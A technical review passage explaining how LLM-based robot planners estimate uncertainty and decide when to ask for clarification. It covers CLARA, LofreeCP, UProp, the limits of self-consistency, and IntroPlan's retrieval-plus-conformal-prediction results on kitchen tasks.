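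Park and colleagues built SaGC, a dataset of about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots in 15 scenes. The commands are split roughly evenly among the three types. GPT-3.5 generated most of them from handwritten examples, and four people checked them. The researchers also tested CLARA on a simulated tabletop and in 18 real scenes where a robot handed objects to people.

| Test and model | Measure | CLARA | Best alternative |
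|---|---|---|---|
| SaGC, InstructGPT | ROC-AUC, clear or not | 0.870 | 0.867 |
| SaGC, GPT-3.5 | ROC-AUC, clear or not | 0.710 | 0.628 |
| SaGC, LLaMA 7B | ROC-AUC, clear or not | 0.725 | 0.736 |
| SaGC, InstructGPT | Accuracy, three types | 71% | 53% |
| Simulated tabletop, InstructGPT | ROC-AUC, clear or not | 0.864 | 0.839 |
| Real handover, InstructGPT | Accuracy, three types | 89% | 72% |

CLARA's confidence score performs about as well as token entropy on SaGC when the model's token probabilities are available. It is more useful with GPT-3.5, for which they were not. CLARA improves three-way accuracy much more than it improves the confidence score, which suggests that most of its advantage comes from splitting the decision into two stages. Varying the prompt context still helped on the tabletop, where ROC-AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.762 without it.

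CLARA checks feasibility only if the answers disagree, so if the model responds to an impossible command with the same action 15 times, the command counts as clear. The distance measure uses word vectors, which probably place Coke and Pepsi close together. An even split between them would then score lower than an even split between Coke and a sponge, although the robot should ask in both cases. Park and colleagues also report that when an object is out of sight, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous and asks the user, even if the robot only needs to look for the object.

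### Conformal prediction from counts

The share of runs that give each answer can replace letter probabilities in conformal prediction, but it is imprecise. With 20 runs, a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculate that cutting the margin to 1 point would take $(1.96/0.02)^2 = 9{,}604$ runs. But they point out that conformal prediction depends on how the scores rank, not on their exact values, and a few dozen runs may be enough for a useful ranking.

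Small counts also produce many ties, since every answer that appears in 7 of 20 runs has the same share. Su and colleagues' method, LofreeCP, adds two terms to break them:

$$N = -F + \lambda_1 H - \lambda_2 S$$

$F$ is the answer's share of the samples. $H$ is the entropy of the sampled answers to the question, divided by the logarithm of the number of samples. $S$ is the cosine similarity between the answer and the most common one, and the score omits this term for the most common answer. Lower scores are better. The developer tunes the two weights on separate examples.

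For the 20 bowl samples, $H$ is 0.82/3.00, or 0.27. With invented weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the plastic bowl scores −0.60 + 0.14 = −0.46. If the metal-bowl answer has a similarity of 0.9, it scores −0.35 + 0.14 − 0.09 = −0.30. A cut-off of −0.25 would keep both, so the robot would ask. The similarity bonus makes sense for trivia, where a close variant of the most common answer is often right too. It suits robots less well because two instructions can differ by one word and have very different consequences.

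Su and colleagues tested LofreeCP with Llama 2 13B on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and 5,000 from WebQuestions, using half of each for calibration. The table compares LofreeCP's average set sizes with those of standard conformal prediction based on the model's probabilities. Both methods achieved the required coverage.

| Questions | Tolerated error rate | LofreeCP | Using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
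| TriviaQA | 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| WebQuestions | 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions | 45% | 1.60 | 2.02 |

On multiple-choice questions, LofreeCP had the smallest sets, or tied for them, in 12 of 16 subjects. In a separate test with 20 samples and a 20% error rate, sets based on frequency alone averaged nearly 6.5 answers, and adding the extra terms to the score reduced the average to 4.27. Sets were smallest at a temperature of 0.75 and larger at both 0.5 and 1.5.

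Like Ensemble Set, LofreeCP can't recover an answer that the model never produces. A calibration question whose right answer is missing from the samples gets an infinite score. If that happened on a quarter of the calibration tasks, a developer who tolerates 15% errors would get an infinite cut-off, and the set would have to include every possible answer to satisfy the guarantee. The lowest error rates allowed in these experiments were 20% on TriviaQA and 35% on WebQuestions, both higher than KnowNo's usual 15%.

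### Uncertainty carried from step to step

In a task with several steps, an uncertain early choice can make later steps look certain. For example, a robot might pick up one of the two bowls at random and then put it in the microwave. Once the robot holds the metal bowl, every run has the same next step, so that step's entropy is zero. Before the robot chose a bowl, the same step had an entropy of 0.69 nats, because the two bowls were equally likely to end up in the microwave.

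Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of each step accordingly. For the second action, $y_2$, the formula is:

$$H(y_2) = H(y_2 \mid y_1) + I(y_2; y_1)$$

The first term, which most sampling methods measure, is the uncertainty that remains once the first action is fixed. The second term is the mutual information between the two actions, or how much the second action depends on the first. In the bowl example, the first term is zero and the mutual information is 0.69. KnowNo instead judges the whole sequence by its least confident step.

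An exact calculation would need to cover every possible sequence of actions, so UProp approximates it. It runs the task ten times and samples ten actions at every step. One of them continues the run, and the others are alternatives the model might have chosen. The more their wording differs from that of the chosen action, the more uncertainty UProp passes on to later steps. A five-step task takes about 500 sampled actions.

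Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five language models. On tasks in a Linux system, its mean ROC-AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, which averaged the entropy of the separate steps. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps made up most of the uncertainty in later steps, and leaving it out lowered the Linux results by 4 to 7 points.

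None of these tasks involved a robot. A household robot couldn't carry out a task ten times to find out how sure it was, so the planner would need a simulator. It would also need a better way to compare actions, since "pick up the metal bowl" and "pick up the plastic bowl" are different actions described in nearly the same words.

### What samples add to probabilities

If a model answers with a single letter and the prompt stays fixed, sampling at a temperature of 1 gives only a noisy estimate of the letter's probability. Sampling is more informative when the model writes out its reasoning first. If a hundred lines of reasoning each had a probability of 0.006 and all ended by choosing the plastic bowl, that answer would have a total probability of 0.6. The probability of any single line of reasoning would not reveal this.

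Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the expected squared error of sampled-answer confidence into two parts:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p - c)^2$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that would give the answer over an unlimited number of runs, $n$ is the number of runs, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only the first term shrinks with more runs. For $p = 0.6$ and 20 runs, it is already 0.012, while the second term is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one, so more runs would barely help.

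On four sets of maths problems, with 64 or 128 samples per problem, agreement among the sampled answers had an average calibration error of 13.4%, compared with 73.1% for the probability of a single line of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also built a hybrid that adds up the probabilities of the distinct lines of reasoning leading to each answer and discards the least likely lines. It lowered the error to 12.4% and matched the accuracy of plain voting with at most half the samples, but it only works with models whose token probabilities are available.

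*How Language Models Fail* (2026) also found that agreement across repeated samples predicted failures much better than uncertainty within a single run, scoring about 0.78 compared with 0.42 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Combining the two signals tended to improve predictions further, but the gains were within the margin of error.

### The same mistake every time

Agreement between runs is a poor guide to correctness when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a planner's model treats metal as safe in a microwave and always chooses the metal bowl because it is nearest. All 20 runs agree, so the semantic entropy is zero and the sampled-answer confidence is 1. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the first part of the error is zero and the second is 1, its maximum.

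In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well errors can be detected on trivia and science questions when a model repeats the same wrong answer. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 when the errors varied between runs but only 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they were self-consistent. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

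High agreement between runs can be a poor sign of correctness, even on questions with only four options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people had collected for a graduate course. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a difficult science question in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. A planner can counteract this by shuffling the options between runs, but shuffling doesn't help if the model lacks the relevant fact.

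Token probabilities sometimes help identify errors that repeated sampling misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples was barely better than chance at identifying the errors among these answers, with ROC-AUCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models. The small amount of probability left on other tokens was a better indicator, with ROC-AUCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

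Planners increasingly use models that reason before they answer, which makes errors rarer but more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so that the weights stayed the same. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning on. This chance rose in all ten comparisons, while the average share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. A robot with a reasoning model would make fewer mistakes, but disagreement between runs would be less likely to reveal the ones that remained.

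A second model can catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this to build a detector that uses the internal activations of two models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the ROC-AUC on self-consistent science errors from 0.79 to 0.87. However, in a smaller test, Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. If both models classify metal as safe to microwave, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, but a retrieved note about metal might.

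## IntroPlan: how retrieved examples of reasoning shape confidence

IntroPlan, which Liang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, adds retrieved notes of this kind to KnowNo's procedure. The planner still lists candidate actions labeled with letters and can use conformal prediction to decide whether to ask. Before the model chooses an action, the program adds three worked examples from a knowledge base to the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning about the current task. The language model needs no further training.

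### Building the knowledge base

The developer starts with a set of training tasks, 400 in the main experiments. Each consists of an instruction, a description of the scene and a label that lists every valid action. The program then goes through the tasks one at a time:

1. The language model lists candidate actions, with a few handwritten examples as a guide.
2. The program shows the model which of these actions people marked as valid, and the model writes a rationale, an explanation of why they are valid.
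3. The program stores the task, the candidate actions, the label and the rationale under the embedding of the instruction.

People only have to mark the valid actions, which is much less work than writing 400 explanations.

One of the handwritten examples pairs the instruction "Put that drink in the top drawer" with a counter holding an orange soda, a Pepsi and an apple. The label lists two valid actions, one for each soda, and the rationale is that "drink" could mean either. Because labels include every valid action, not just the one the user had in mind, the knowledge base contains examples of ambiguity as well as danger. If the planner retrieves an entry like this for the Coke and the Pepsi, it should keep its confidence in the two cans about equal, and the robot should ask which one the user wants.

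Some labels reflect preferences. In another example, the user wants to get rid of a can that has probably expired, and a Coke and a Sprite are on the counter. The label allows the robot to recycle either can but not to put the Coke in the landfill bin. A planner that retrieves this entry adopts a preference for recycling, even if the household doesn't share it.

Liang and colleagues call the entries "post-hoc rationalizations", and some of them read that way. For a request for something with caffeine, the model's rationale ends with the statement that "C and E are the ground truth actions", which isn't a reason. Another entry concerns putting a plastic, ceramic or melamine plate in the microwave. Its label accepts the first two, but the rationale never mentions melamine. A planner that retrieves this entry learns that melamine was rejected but not why, which is little help if the next scene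 has a melamine bowl. Labels ensure that the stored conclusions match human judgment, but not that the explanations are good.

### What happens without labels

One shortcut is to let the model write its examples without seeing the right answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this with GPT-3 on arithmetic problems in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. Their Retrieval-Q-CoT method finds similar questions, has the model reason through each one step by step, and adds the results to the prompt as examples. Liang and colleagues later used it as a baseline for IntroPlan.

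Without any examples, GPT-3 got 128 of 600 problems wrong. With similar examples in the prompt, it still failed on 46.9% of those 128, compared with 25.8% when the examples were random. GPT-3 tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, so the retrieved examples contained that mistake several times. In one problem, a chef has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, each potato takes 9 minutes, and GPT-3 has to work out how long the rest will take. The retrieved examples were also about potatoes, and in each of them GPT-3 had tried to calculate the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. It did the same here and answered 135 minutes. With random examples, it gave the correct answer of 63 minutes.

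Retrieval did better when people had supplied the reasoning, as these accuracy figures show:

| Problem set | Source of the stored reasoning | Similar examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | GPT-3, without labels | 82.8% | 86.2% |
| GSM8K | Human annotation | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| AQuA | Human annotation | 39.7% | 36.2% |

The problem sets differ in other ways too, and the gap on GSM8K is tiny, but the failures on MultiArith make the explanation fairly convincing.

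The same could easily happen in a kitchen. A model that treats metal as safe in microwaves would write that mistake into every entry about microwaves, and the planner would retrieve those entries when choosing between the two bowls. If the label allows only the plastic bowl, the model has to find a reason to exclude the metal one. Zhang and colleagues found that one or two wrong examples out of eight did little harm. IntroPlan retrieves only three, so a single bad entry makes up a third of the examples it retrieves.

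### Planning a new task

Once the three closest entries are in the prompt, the model lists candidate actions for the current scene and writes its own rationale, this time without a label.

Liang and colleagues give the example "Put the ipad in the microwave for drying". The retrieved entries are about drying a shirt in a microwave, warming food on plates, and choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl. None of them mentions electronics, but the model wrote that the instruction was unsafe because it involved an electronic device. It then chose "an option not listed here", which the prompt in the safety experiments tells it to use for unsafe instructions. This option can therefore mean either that the instruction should be refused or that the right action is missing from the list, and the robot would need the rationale to distinguish the two.

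The planner retrieves examples of how to reason about a kitchen, not facts about the kitchen the robot is in. Liang and colleagues contrast this with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up existing documents to improve a system's answers. IntroPlan still depends on an accurate description of the scene. If the object detector mixes up the two bowls, the entry about metal will make the planner more confident in the wrong bowl.

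### Direct and conformal prediction

One of IntroPlan's two ways to turn reasoning into a decision is direct prediction, in which the model writes a rationale and then names the valid actions. The robot acts if the model names only one action and asks for clarification if it names several. This method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with models that don't provide them. But the developer can't choose an error rate, and there is no statistical guarantee.

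For conformal prediction, the program adds a question after the rationale: "Which option is correct? Answer with a single letter." It reads the probability of each letter and keeps the options above a threshold, as in KnowNo. The only difference is that the probabilities depend on the retrieved examples and the rationale as well as the task.

In the example of the two bowls, the invented probabilities without retrieval were 0.55 for plastic and 0.38 for metal. Both were above the threshold of 0.15, so the robot asked which bowl to use. With retrieval, the planner finds the entry about metal in microwaves and writes a rationale that rules out the metal bowl. The new probabilities for the bowls in the table are also invented, but those for the cookie trays come from an illustration by Liang and colleagues, in which the user says "Please bake some cookies for me!" and the threshold is also 0.15.

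| Scene | Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls | Plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.91 | yes |
| Bowls | Metal bowl in the microwave | 0.05 | no |
| Bowls | The other three options together | 0.04 | no |
| Cookies | Metal tray in the oven | 0.58 | yes |
| Cookies | Glass tray in the oven | 0.32 | yes |
| Cookies | Plastic tray in the oven | 0.04 | no |
| Cookies | Oven on with no tray inside | 0.03 | no |
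| Cookies | An option not listed here | 0.03 | no |

The robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking. In the cookie scene, two options remain, so the robot asks which tray to use, and the user picks the glass one. A robot that took the most probable option would have used the metal tray.

In the cookie illustration, the retrieved entry is about a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on a cooktop, where only the metal bowl is valid. To use this entry well, the model has to apply the reason (plastic is unsafe to heat) without assuming that the new task also has only one valid answer.

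Liang and colleagues also show two scenes in which IntroPlan and KnowNo kept different sets of options at a target success rate of 85%. Asked to bring "the sponge" from a counter with a clean and a dirty one, KnowNo kept only the clean sponge, while IntroPlan kept both. Asked to put "the bowl" on a stove, KnowNo kept the metal bowl, the plastic bowl and the catch-all option, while IntroPlan kept only the metal bowl. Liang and colleagues chose these scenes as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often such differences occur. But IntroPlan's set was larger than KnowNo's in the first scene and smaller in the second, and a method that only made the model more confident would not have added the dirty sponge.

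### Keeping the threshold honest

For each calibration task, the planner must retrieve entries and write a rationale without seeing the label, just as it will for new tasks. If the knowledge base contains the task's own entry, the search will find it first because the instructions are identical, and the prompt will contain the answer. The model would then look more reliable than it is, and the threshold would be too high. Liang and colleagues use 400 examples for the knowledge base and 400 for calibration, and they describe the data as a "calibration or training dataset", so it matters that the two uses don't overlap. Their measured success rates followed the targets, which suggests that any leak of answers was not serious.

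Asking for a single letter also works poorly for ambiguous tasks, because the letters' probabilities can't add up to more than 1 and valid options have to split that total. With three equally good trays, each would get at most 0.33. If the threshold in the cookie scene were 0.35 instead of 0.15, the glass tray would be excluded and the robot would use the metal one without asking, even though both were valid according to the rationale.

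Calibration partly prevents this. At a tolerated error rate of 15%, if the user's intended option scores 0.32 or less in more than 15% of the calibration tasks, the threshold will be no higher than 0.32. Calibrating mostly on clear instructions removes this protection.

### Confidence after a written rationale

A model that has just written three sentences in favour of the plastic bowl is likely to give the matching letter a high probability. This is useful if the rationale is right, and Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They gave seven language models more than 15,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, once with an immediate answer and once with step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall, and it made all seven more confident, with a larger increase for wrong answers than for right ones.

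With written reasoning, calibration error rose for five of the seven models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it went from 0.11 to 0.28, while for GPT-4o it fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. Part of the change comes from answers that improved with reasoning, so Fu and colleagues also measured calibration error on only the questions where a model chose the same option with and without it. On those questions, reasoning raised the models' confidence, and calibration error rose for all seven, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09).

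These models had no retrieved examples and are now old, so the effect may differ in size in IntroPlan. The probabilities also still contain some information about whether an answer is correct. In one case, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave it 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning.

Conformal prediction can correct for general overconfidence by adjusting the threshold, but it can't correct a rationale that favors the wrong option. If wrong rationales leave the right option with a probability of only 0.01 on 10% of tasks, a developer who tolerates 15% errors can still end up with a high threshold, and the robot makes those mistakes without asking. If this happens on 20% of tasks, the threshold has to fall to 0.01, and the robot asks for help on nearly every task.

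### Scoring whole sets of options

Liang and colleagues also tried a version of conformal prediction that deals with ambiguity directly. For each possible set of options, the program prompts the model to judge whether the set contains all the valid options and no others, then reads the probability of "Y" for yes. Five options form 31 non-empty sets, so this takes many more queries than prompting once for the one correct letter.

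Calibration works as before, except that the score for each example is now 1 minus the probability of "Y" for the true set of valid options. For a new task, the planner keeps every set above the threshold, and the resulting collection contains the true set at the chosen rate. The robot acts only if the collection has a single set with a single option.

This rule makes the robot very cautious. In the two-bowl example, suppose the model gives "Y" a probability of 0.88 for the plastic bowl alone and 0.20 for both bowls together, and the threshold is 0.15. Both sets pass, so the robot asks, even though the single-letter version had selected only the plastic bowl. Any one of the other 30 sets can trigger a question like this. A higher probability for one letter also leaves less for the others, but the program queries the model about each set separately, so the model could answer "Y" with high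 probability for several sets that contradict each other.

In tests with GPT-4 Turbo, IntroPlan with this method asked fewer unnecessary questions than two baselines at most of the high targets. As the target approached 100%, all three became conservative because they had to include almost every set.

Unlike a single prediction set, the collection can separate task ambiguity from epistemic uncertainty. There is task ambiguity if the only set to pass contains both the glass and metal trays, because the model predicts that both are valid and the user should choose. There is epistemic uncertainty if the metal tray alone and the plastic tray alone pass as separate sets, because the prediction leaves open which one is valid. But the rule for acting combines all the sets and counts the options, so the robot asks the user in both cases.

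### Is it introspection?

Liang and colleagues borrow the term "introspective" from work on how people use knowledge of their own abilities to guide their reasoning. The term also has an older meaning in planning research. *Introspective Reasoning in a Case-Based Planner* describes a system that reuses stored plans and compares its own reasoning with a list of statements about how it ought to reason. When it detects that it has retrieved a poor match, it looks for the cause and changes its index to find the better plan next time. IntroPlan's algorithm has no such step, and it uses the three closest entries even if all of them are poor matches.

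Researchers who study language models use the word "introspection" more narrowly. Under the fairly permissive definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helps cause the description. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds that the model should judge its own state better than another model could from the same outside information. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does not count reports that a model infers from text it has already written.

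IntroPlan doesn't meet even the permissive definition, because its rationales describe bowls, trays and instructions rather than the model. The letter probabilities do come from inside the model, but the program reads them off, as it does in KnowNo. A second language model given the same three entries and scene could write a similar rationale. IntroPlan's confidence comes from new reasoning based on examples, so "example-guided planning" would be a more accurate name.

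It is unclear whether real introspection would work better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for introspection mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

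The more practical problem for a robot, which Liang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method can't distinguish between types of uncertainty. If the set contains the glass and metal trays, the robot asks the user which to use, and either is safe. If it contains the metal and plastic trays because the model is uncertain whether plastic melts, the robot asks the same question, and a user who trusts it may well choose plastic.

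## What the IntroPlan experiments found

Liang and colleagues found that IntroPlan picked out exactly the valid actions far more often than KnowNo did, and asked far fewer unnecessary questions. These gains are mostly convincing for the tasks tested, but it is less clear how far they extend to others, because the tested tasks are narrow. A few of the published numbers are also inconsistent with each other.

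### Three sets of tasks

In every test, the planner received a scene and an instruction as text and returned a set of options. The scores are based only on that set, so mistakes in carrying out an action, such as dropping a bowl, don't affect them.

The first task set, Mobile Manipulation, comes from KnowNo and is set in an office kitchen. Each scene has three of 18 possible objects on a counter, near drawers, bins, a microwave and a cooktop. Some instructions are simple ("Bring me a Coke"), while others need inference. With a Pepsi and a bag of rice chips on the counter, "It is too sweet. Can you dispose of it?" has to mean the Pepsi.

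Liang and colleagues built the second set, Safe Mobile Manipulation, by adding an oven, a deep fryer, electronics, clothes and cookware in several materials. Some of its instructions have only one safe reading, some leave several safe options, and some, such as "Put the metal bowl in the microwave", are dangerous however the planner reads them. The third set, Tabletop Rearrangement, closely follows KnowNo's simulated tabletop of blocks and bowls.

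Each set has 400 tasks for training or calibration and 200 for testing. Mobile Manipulation also has 200 clear instructions, 200 ambiguous ones and 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The experiments used GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and a 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models have long since surpassed both.

The environments in these experiments contain very few objects, whereas the kitchens in *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, contain 22.8 on average, drawn from more than 750. The knowledge base for Mobile Manipulation stores 400 tasks about the same few drinks and snacks, so a new task probably closely resembles one of them. The main results therefore show how well a planner reuses examples of almost the same problem.

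### Why success and help rates were not enough

A planner succeeds in these tests if the options it keeps include the action the user has in mind. It would almost always succeed by keeping all five options every time, and would succeed half the time by guessing between Coke and Pepsi. Neither the success rate nor the help rate shows whether a planner's questions are useful or pointless.

Liang and colleagues therefore added several measures:

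- The **exact set rate** is the share of tasks on which the set equals the set of all valid actions.
- The **over-ask rate** is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks anyway.
- The **over-step rate** is the share of the robot's confident decisions that are wrong.
- The **non-compliant contamination rate** is the share of sets with an option that doesn't follow the instruction.
- The **unsafe contamination rate** is the share of sets with a potentially unsafe option.

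The cookie scene from the previous section illustrates most of them. The glass and metal trays are both valid, the plastic tray would melt, and the user wants the glass one.

| Options in the set | Success? | Exact set? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass tray, metal tray | yes | yes | nothing, the robot asks which tray to use |
| Glass tray | yes | no | over-step: the robot guesses and is lucky |
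| Metal tray | no | no | over-step: the robot guesses and is unlucky |
| Glass, metal and plastic trays | yes | no | unsafe contamination |
| Glass tray, metal tray, oven with no tray | yes | no | non-compliant contamination |

A lucky guess counts as an over-step because the robot had no basis for its confidence. On their project page, Liang and colleagues say that KnowNo over-stepped when it kept only the clean sponge, even though that was a valid choice.

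The exact set rate is the strictest of these measures, but it counts all errors equally. A set that leaves out the metal tray and a set that adds the plastic one both count as misses, though only the second could lead to plastic melting in the oven. Telling such errors apart requires the over-ask, over-step and contamination rates.

### Direct prediction beat the version with a guarantee

These are the main results with GPT-4 Turbo on the 200 test tasks of Safe Mobile Manipulation:

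| Method | Exact sets | Success | Over-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntroPlan, direct prediction | 93.0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| IntroPlan, conformal prediction, 85% target | 58.0% | 87.5% | 6.4% |
| KnowNo, 85% target | 37.5% | 84.5% | 51.3% |

The two conformal methods are the fairest to compare because they use the same kind of threshold and the same target. With retrieved examples and a rationale, the over-ask rate fell from about half of the unambiguous tasks to about one in sixteen, with no loss of success. This reflects a big improvement in the underlying confidence estimates.

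More surprisingly, IntroPlan did much better without conformal prediction. The target success rate partly explains this. An exact set always contains the action the user wants, so the exact set rate can't be higher than the success rate. A planner with a target of 85% success that reaches 87.5% can get at most 87.5% exact sets, which is below the 93.0% of direct prediction.

But conformal IntroPlan fell well short of that ceiling. On 59 of the 200 tasks, its set contained the intended action but was wrong because it had an extra option or lacked another valid one. A single threshold makes such errors hard to avoid. Suppose three equally good trays score 0.32 each in one scene, while in another the plastic bowl scores 0.62 and the metal bowl 0.34. A threshold of 0.30 keeps all three trays but also the metal bowl, and raising it to 0.40 removes the metal bowl but also the trays. In direct prediction,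 the model can write "A, B and C" for the first scene and "A" for the second.

The success rates of direct and conformal prediction are hard to compare because KnowNo's 84.5% mostly reflects the target success rate that the researchers chose. With a target of 95%, KnowNo would have succeeded more often and asked more questions. Direct prediction has no such setting, so its 96.5% is the rate the model achieved without a target.

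Liang and colleagues ran a fairer test by varying the target and comparing the conformal methods at each level. IntroPlan had more exact sets, smaller sets and a lower help rate than KnowNo on both kitchen task sets. On the tabletop, exact sets became much rarer for all the conformal methods as the target approached 100%, because a few very confusing tasks forced the threshold so low that the sets included many invalid options.

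Direct prediction has no formal guarantee, but it succeeded on 193 of 200 test tasks (96.5%), so its true success rate on similar tasks is at least about 93%, with 95% confidence. Like the conformal guarantee, this estimate requires new tasks to resemble the old ones. These results favour direct prediction for a developer who is happy with a 96.5% success rate, but conformal prediction is valuable to one who needs a higher rate, because it lets them choose the error rate in advance.

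### Fewer questions about clear tasks, not about ambiguous ones

Retrieved knowledge should make a planner more confident about the two bowls and leave it undecided between the two sodas. The separate sets of clear and ambiguous instructions come close to testing this. The table shows how often the robot asked for help:

| Method | GPT-3.5, clear | GPT-3.5, ambiguous | GPT-4, clear | GPT-4, ambiguous |
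|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 67.0% | 86.5% | 36.5% | 85.5% |
| Prompt Set with reasoning | 32.5% | 92.0% | 16.5% | 89.0% |
| Auto-CoT | 2.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% | 89.0% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 12.0% | 74.0% | 8.5% | 88.5% |
| IntroPlan, direct | 14.5% | 97.5% | 1.0% | 90.5% |

Prompt Set with reasoning has the model explain its reasoning before it lists the possible actions. Retrieval-Q-CoT retrieves examples that are similar to the new task and that the model worked through without seeing the right answers. Auto-CoT, from the same paper by Zhang and colleagues, groups the training questions into clusters and picks examples from across the clusters, so the examples are varied rather than similar to the new task.

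With GPT-3.5, Auto-CoT almost never asked for clarification when an instruction was clear, but it also failed to ask about 39.5% of the ambiguous ones. It had become more confident about both kinds of instruction. IntroPlan asked about few clear instructions and nearly all ambiguous ones, as expected if its examples teach it to tell the two apart.

GPT-4 Turbo was good at noticing ambiguity with every method, so IntroPlan mainly helped by reducing needless questions. With IntroPlan, it asked for clarification on 2 of the 200 clear instructions. On the 200 ambiguous ones, it acted without asking in 19 cases, but its set missed the intended action in only 3 cases overall. Guessing between two equally likely options would have failed about half the time, so some of those 19 tasks probably accepted either action, as "Bring me a cola" does.

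These results are the best evidence that IntroPlan treats the two kinds of scene differently. They do not show that it can tell the user which kind of uncertainty it has, and many of the clear instructions need no special knowledge.

The evidence about over-stepping is less certain for the variant that scores whole sets of options. In a version of the paper from February 2024, Retrieval-Q-CoT had an over-step rate of zero at every target, and IntroPlan came close. In the later version, last revised in February 2025, IntroPlan over-stepped less than both baselines at every target. A planner that rarely acts alone can also achieve a low over-step rate more easily, because it makes few confident decisions that could be wrong.

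### Labels mattered more than retrieval

IntroPlan differs from an ordinary prompt in several ways, and the baselines partly separate them. These are the results for the methods without conformal prediction, again with GPT-4 Turbo on Safe Mobile Manipulation:

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Exact sets | Success | Non-compliant | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Set | fixed, no reasoning | 73.5% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
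| Prompt Set with reasoning | fixed, with reasoning | 79.0% | 87.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Auto-CoT | varied, reasoning without labels | 77.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | similar, reasoning without labels | 81.5% | 88.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| IntroPlan | similar, reasoning from labels | 93.0% | 96.5% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

Adding reasoning to the fixed examples raised the exact set rate by 5.5 points. Replacing the fixed examples with retrieved ones added 2.5 points, which is 5 tasks out of 200 and could easily be chance. Showing the model the valid actions before it wrote the stored rationales added another 11.5 points, or 23 tasks, which is too large a difference to put down to chance.

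GPT-3.5 depended on the labels even more. Retrieval-Q-CoT got 47.0% of sets exactly right, no better than Prompt Set, while IntroPlan got 80.5%. Liang and colleagues suggest that without the right answers, the model may have stored misleading reasoning, which fits what Zhang and colleagues saw with arithmetic problems.

It is less clear whether the explanations help much. Each IntroPlan entry contains a list of valid actions as well as an explanation, and none of these baselines retrieves the list alone. A planner given only "metal bowl, plastic bowl, microwave: the plastic bowl is valid" might do nearly as well. Some of the stored explanations are poor, so this comparison would be worth making.

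### Dangerous scenes

Liang and colleagues also report results for safety tasks alone. The February 2024 version of the paper describes this set as 200 examples, but the results probably cover only 100, because all the percentages are whole numbers. With 200 examples, about half the percentages should end in .5.

| Method | GPT-3.5, exact sets | GPT-3.5, unsafe | GPT-4, exact sets | GPT-4, unsafe |
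|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, 85% target | 7% | 85% | 22% | 64% |
| Prompt Set | 15% | 85% | 54% | 31% |
| Prompt Set with reasoning | 50% | 34% | 44% | 54% |
| Retrieval-Q-CoT | 39% | 50% | 54% | 40% |
| IntroPlan, direct | 93% | 5% | 90% | 6% |

Although KnowNo reached 83% success here with GPT-4, close to its target, 64% of its sets of options contained an unsafe one. A user given such a set has to notice the unsafe option to avoid choosing it.

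IntroPlan did about equally well with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although GPT-4 was much better with Prompt Set. The labelled examples seem to have supplied nearly everything the weaker model lacked. Reasoning without them was much less reliable. It helped GPT-3.5 but made GPT-4 worse, raising the share of sets with unsafe options from 31% to 54%.

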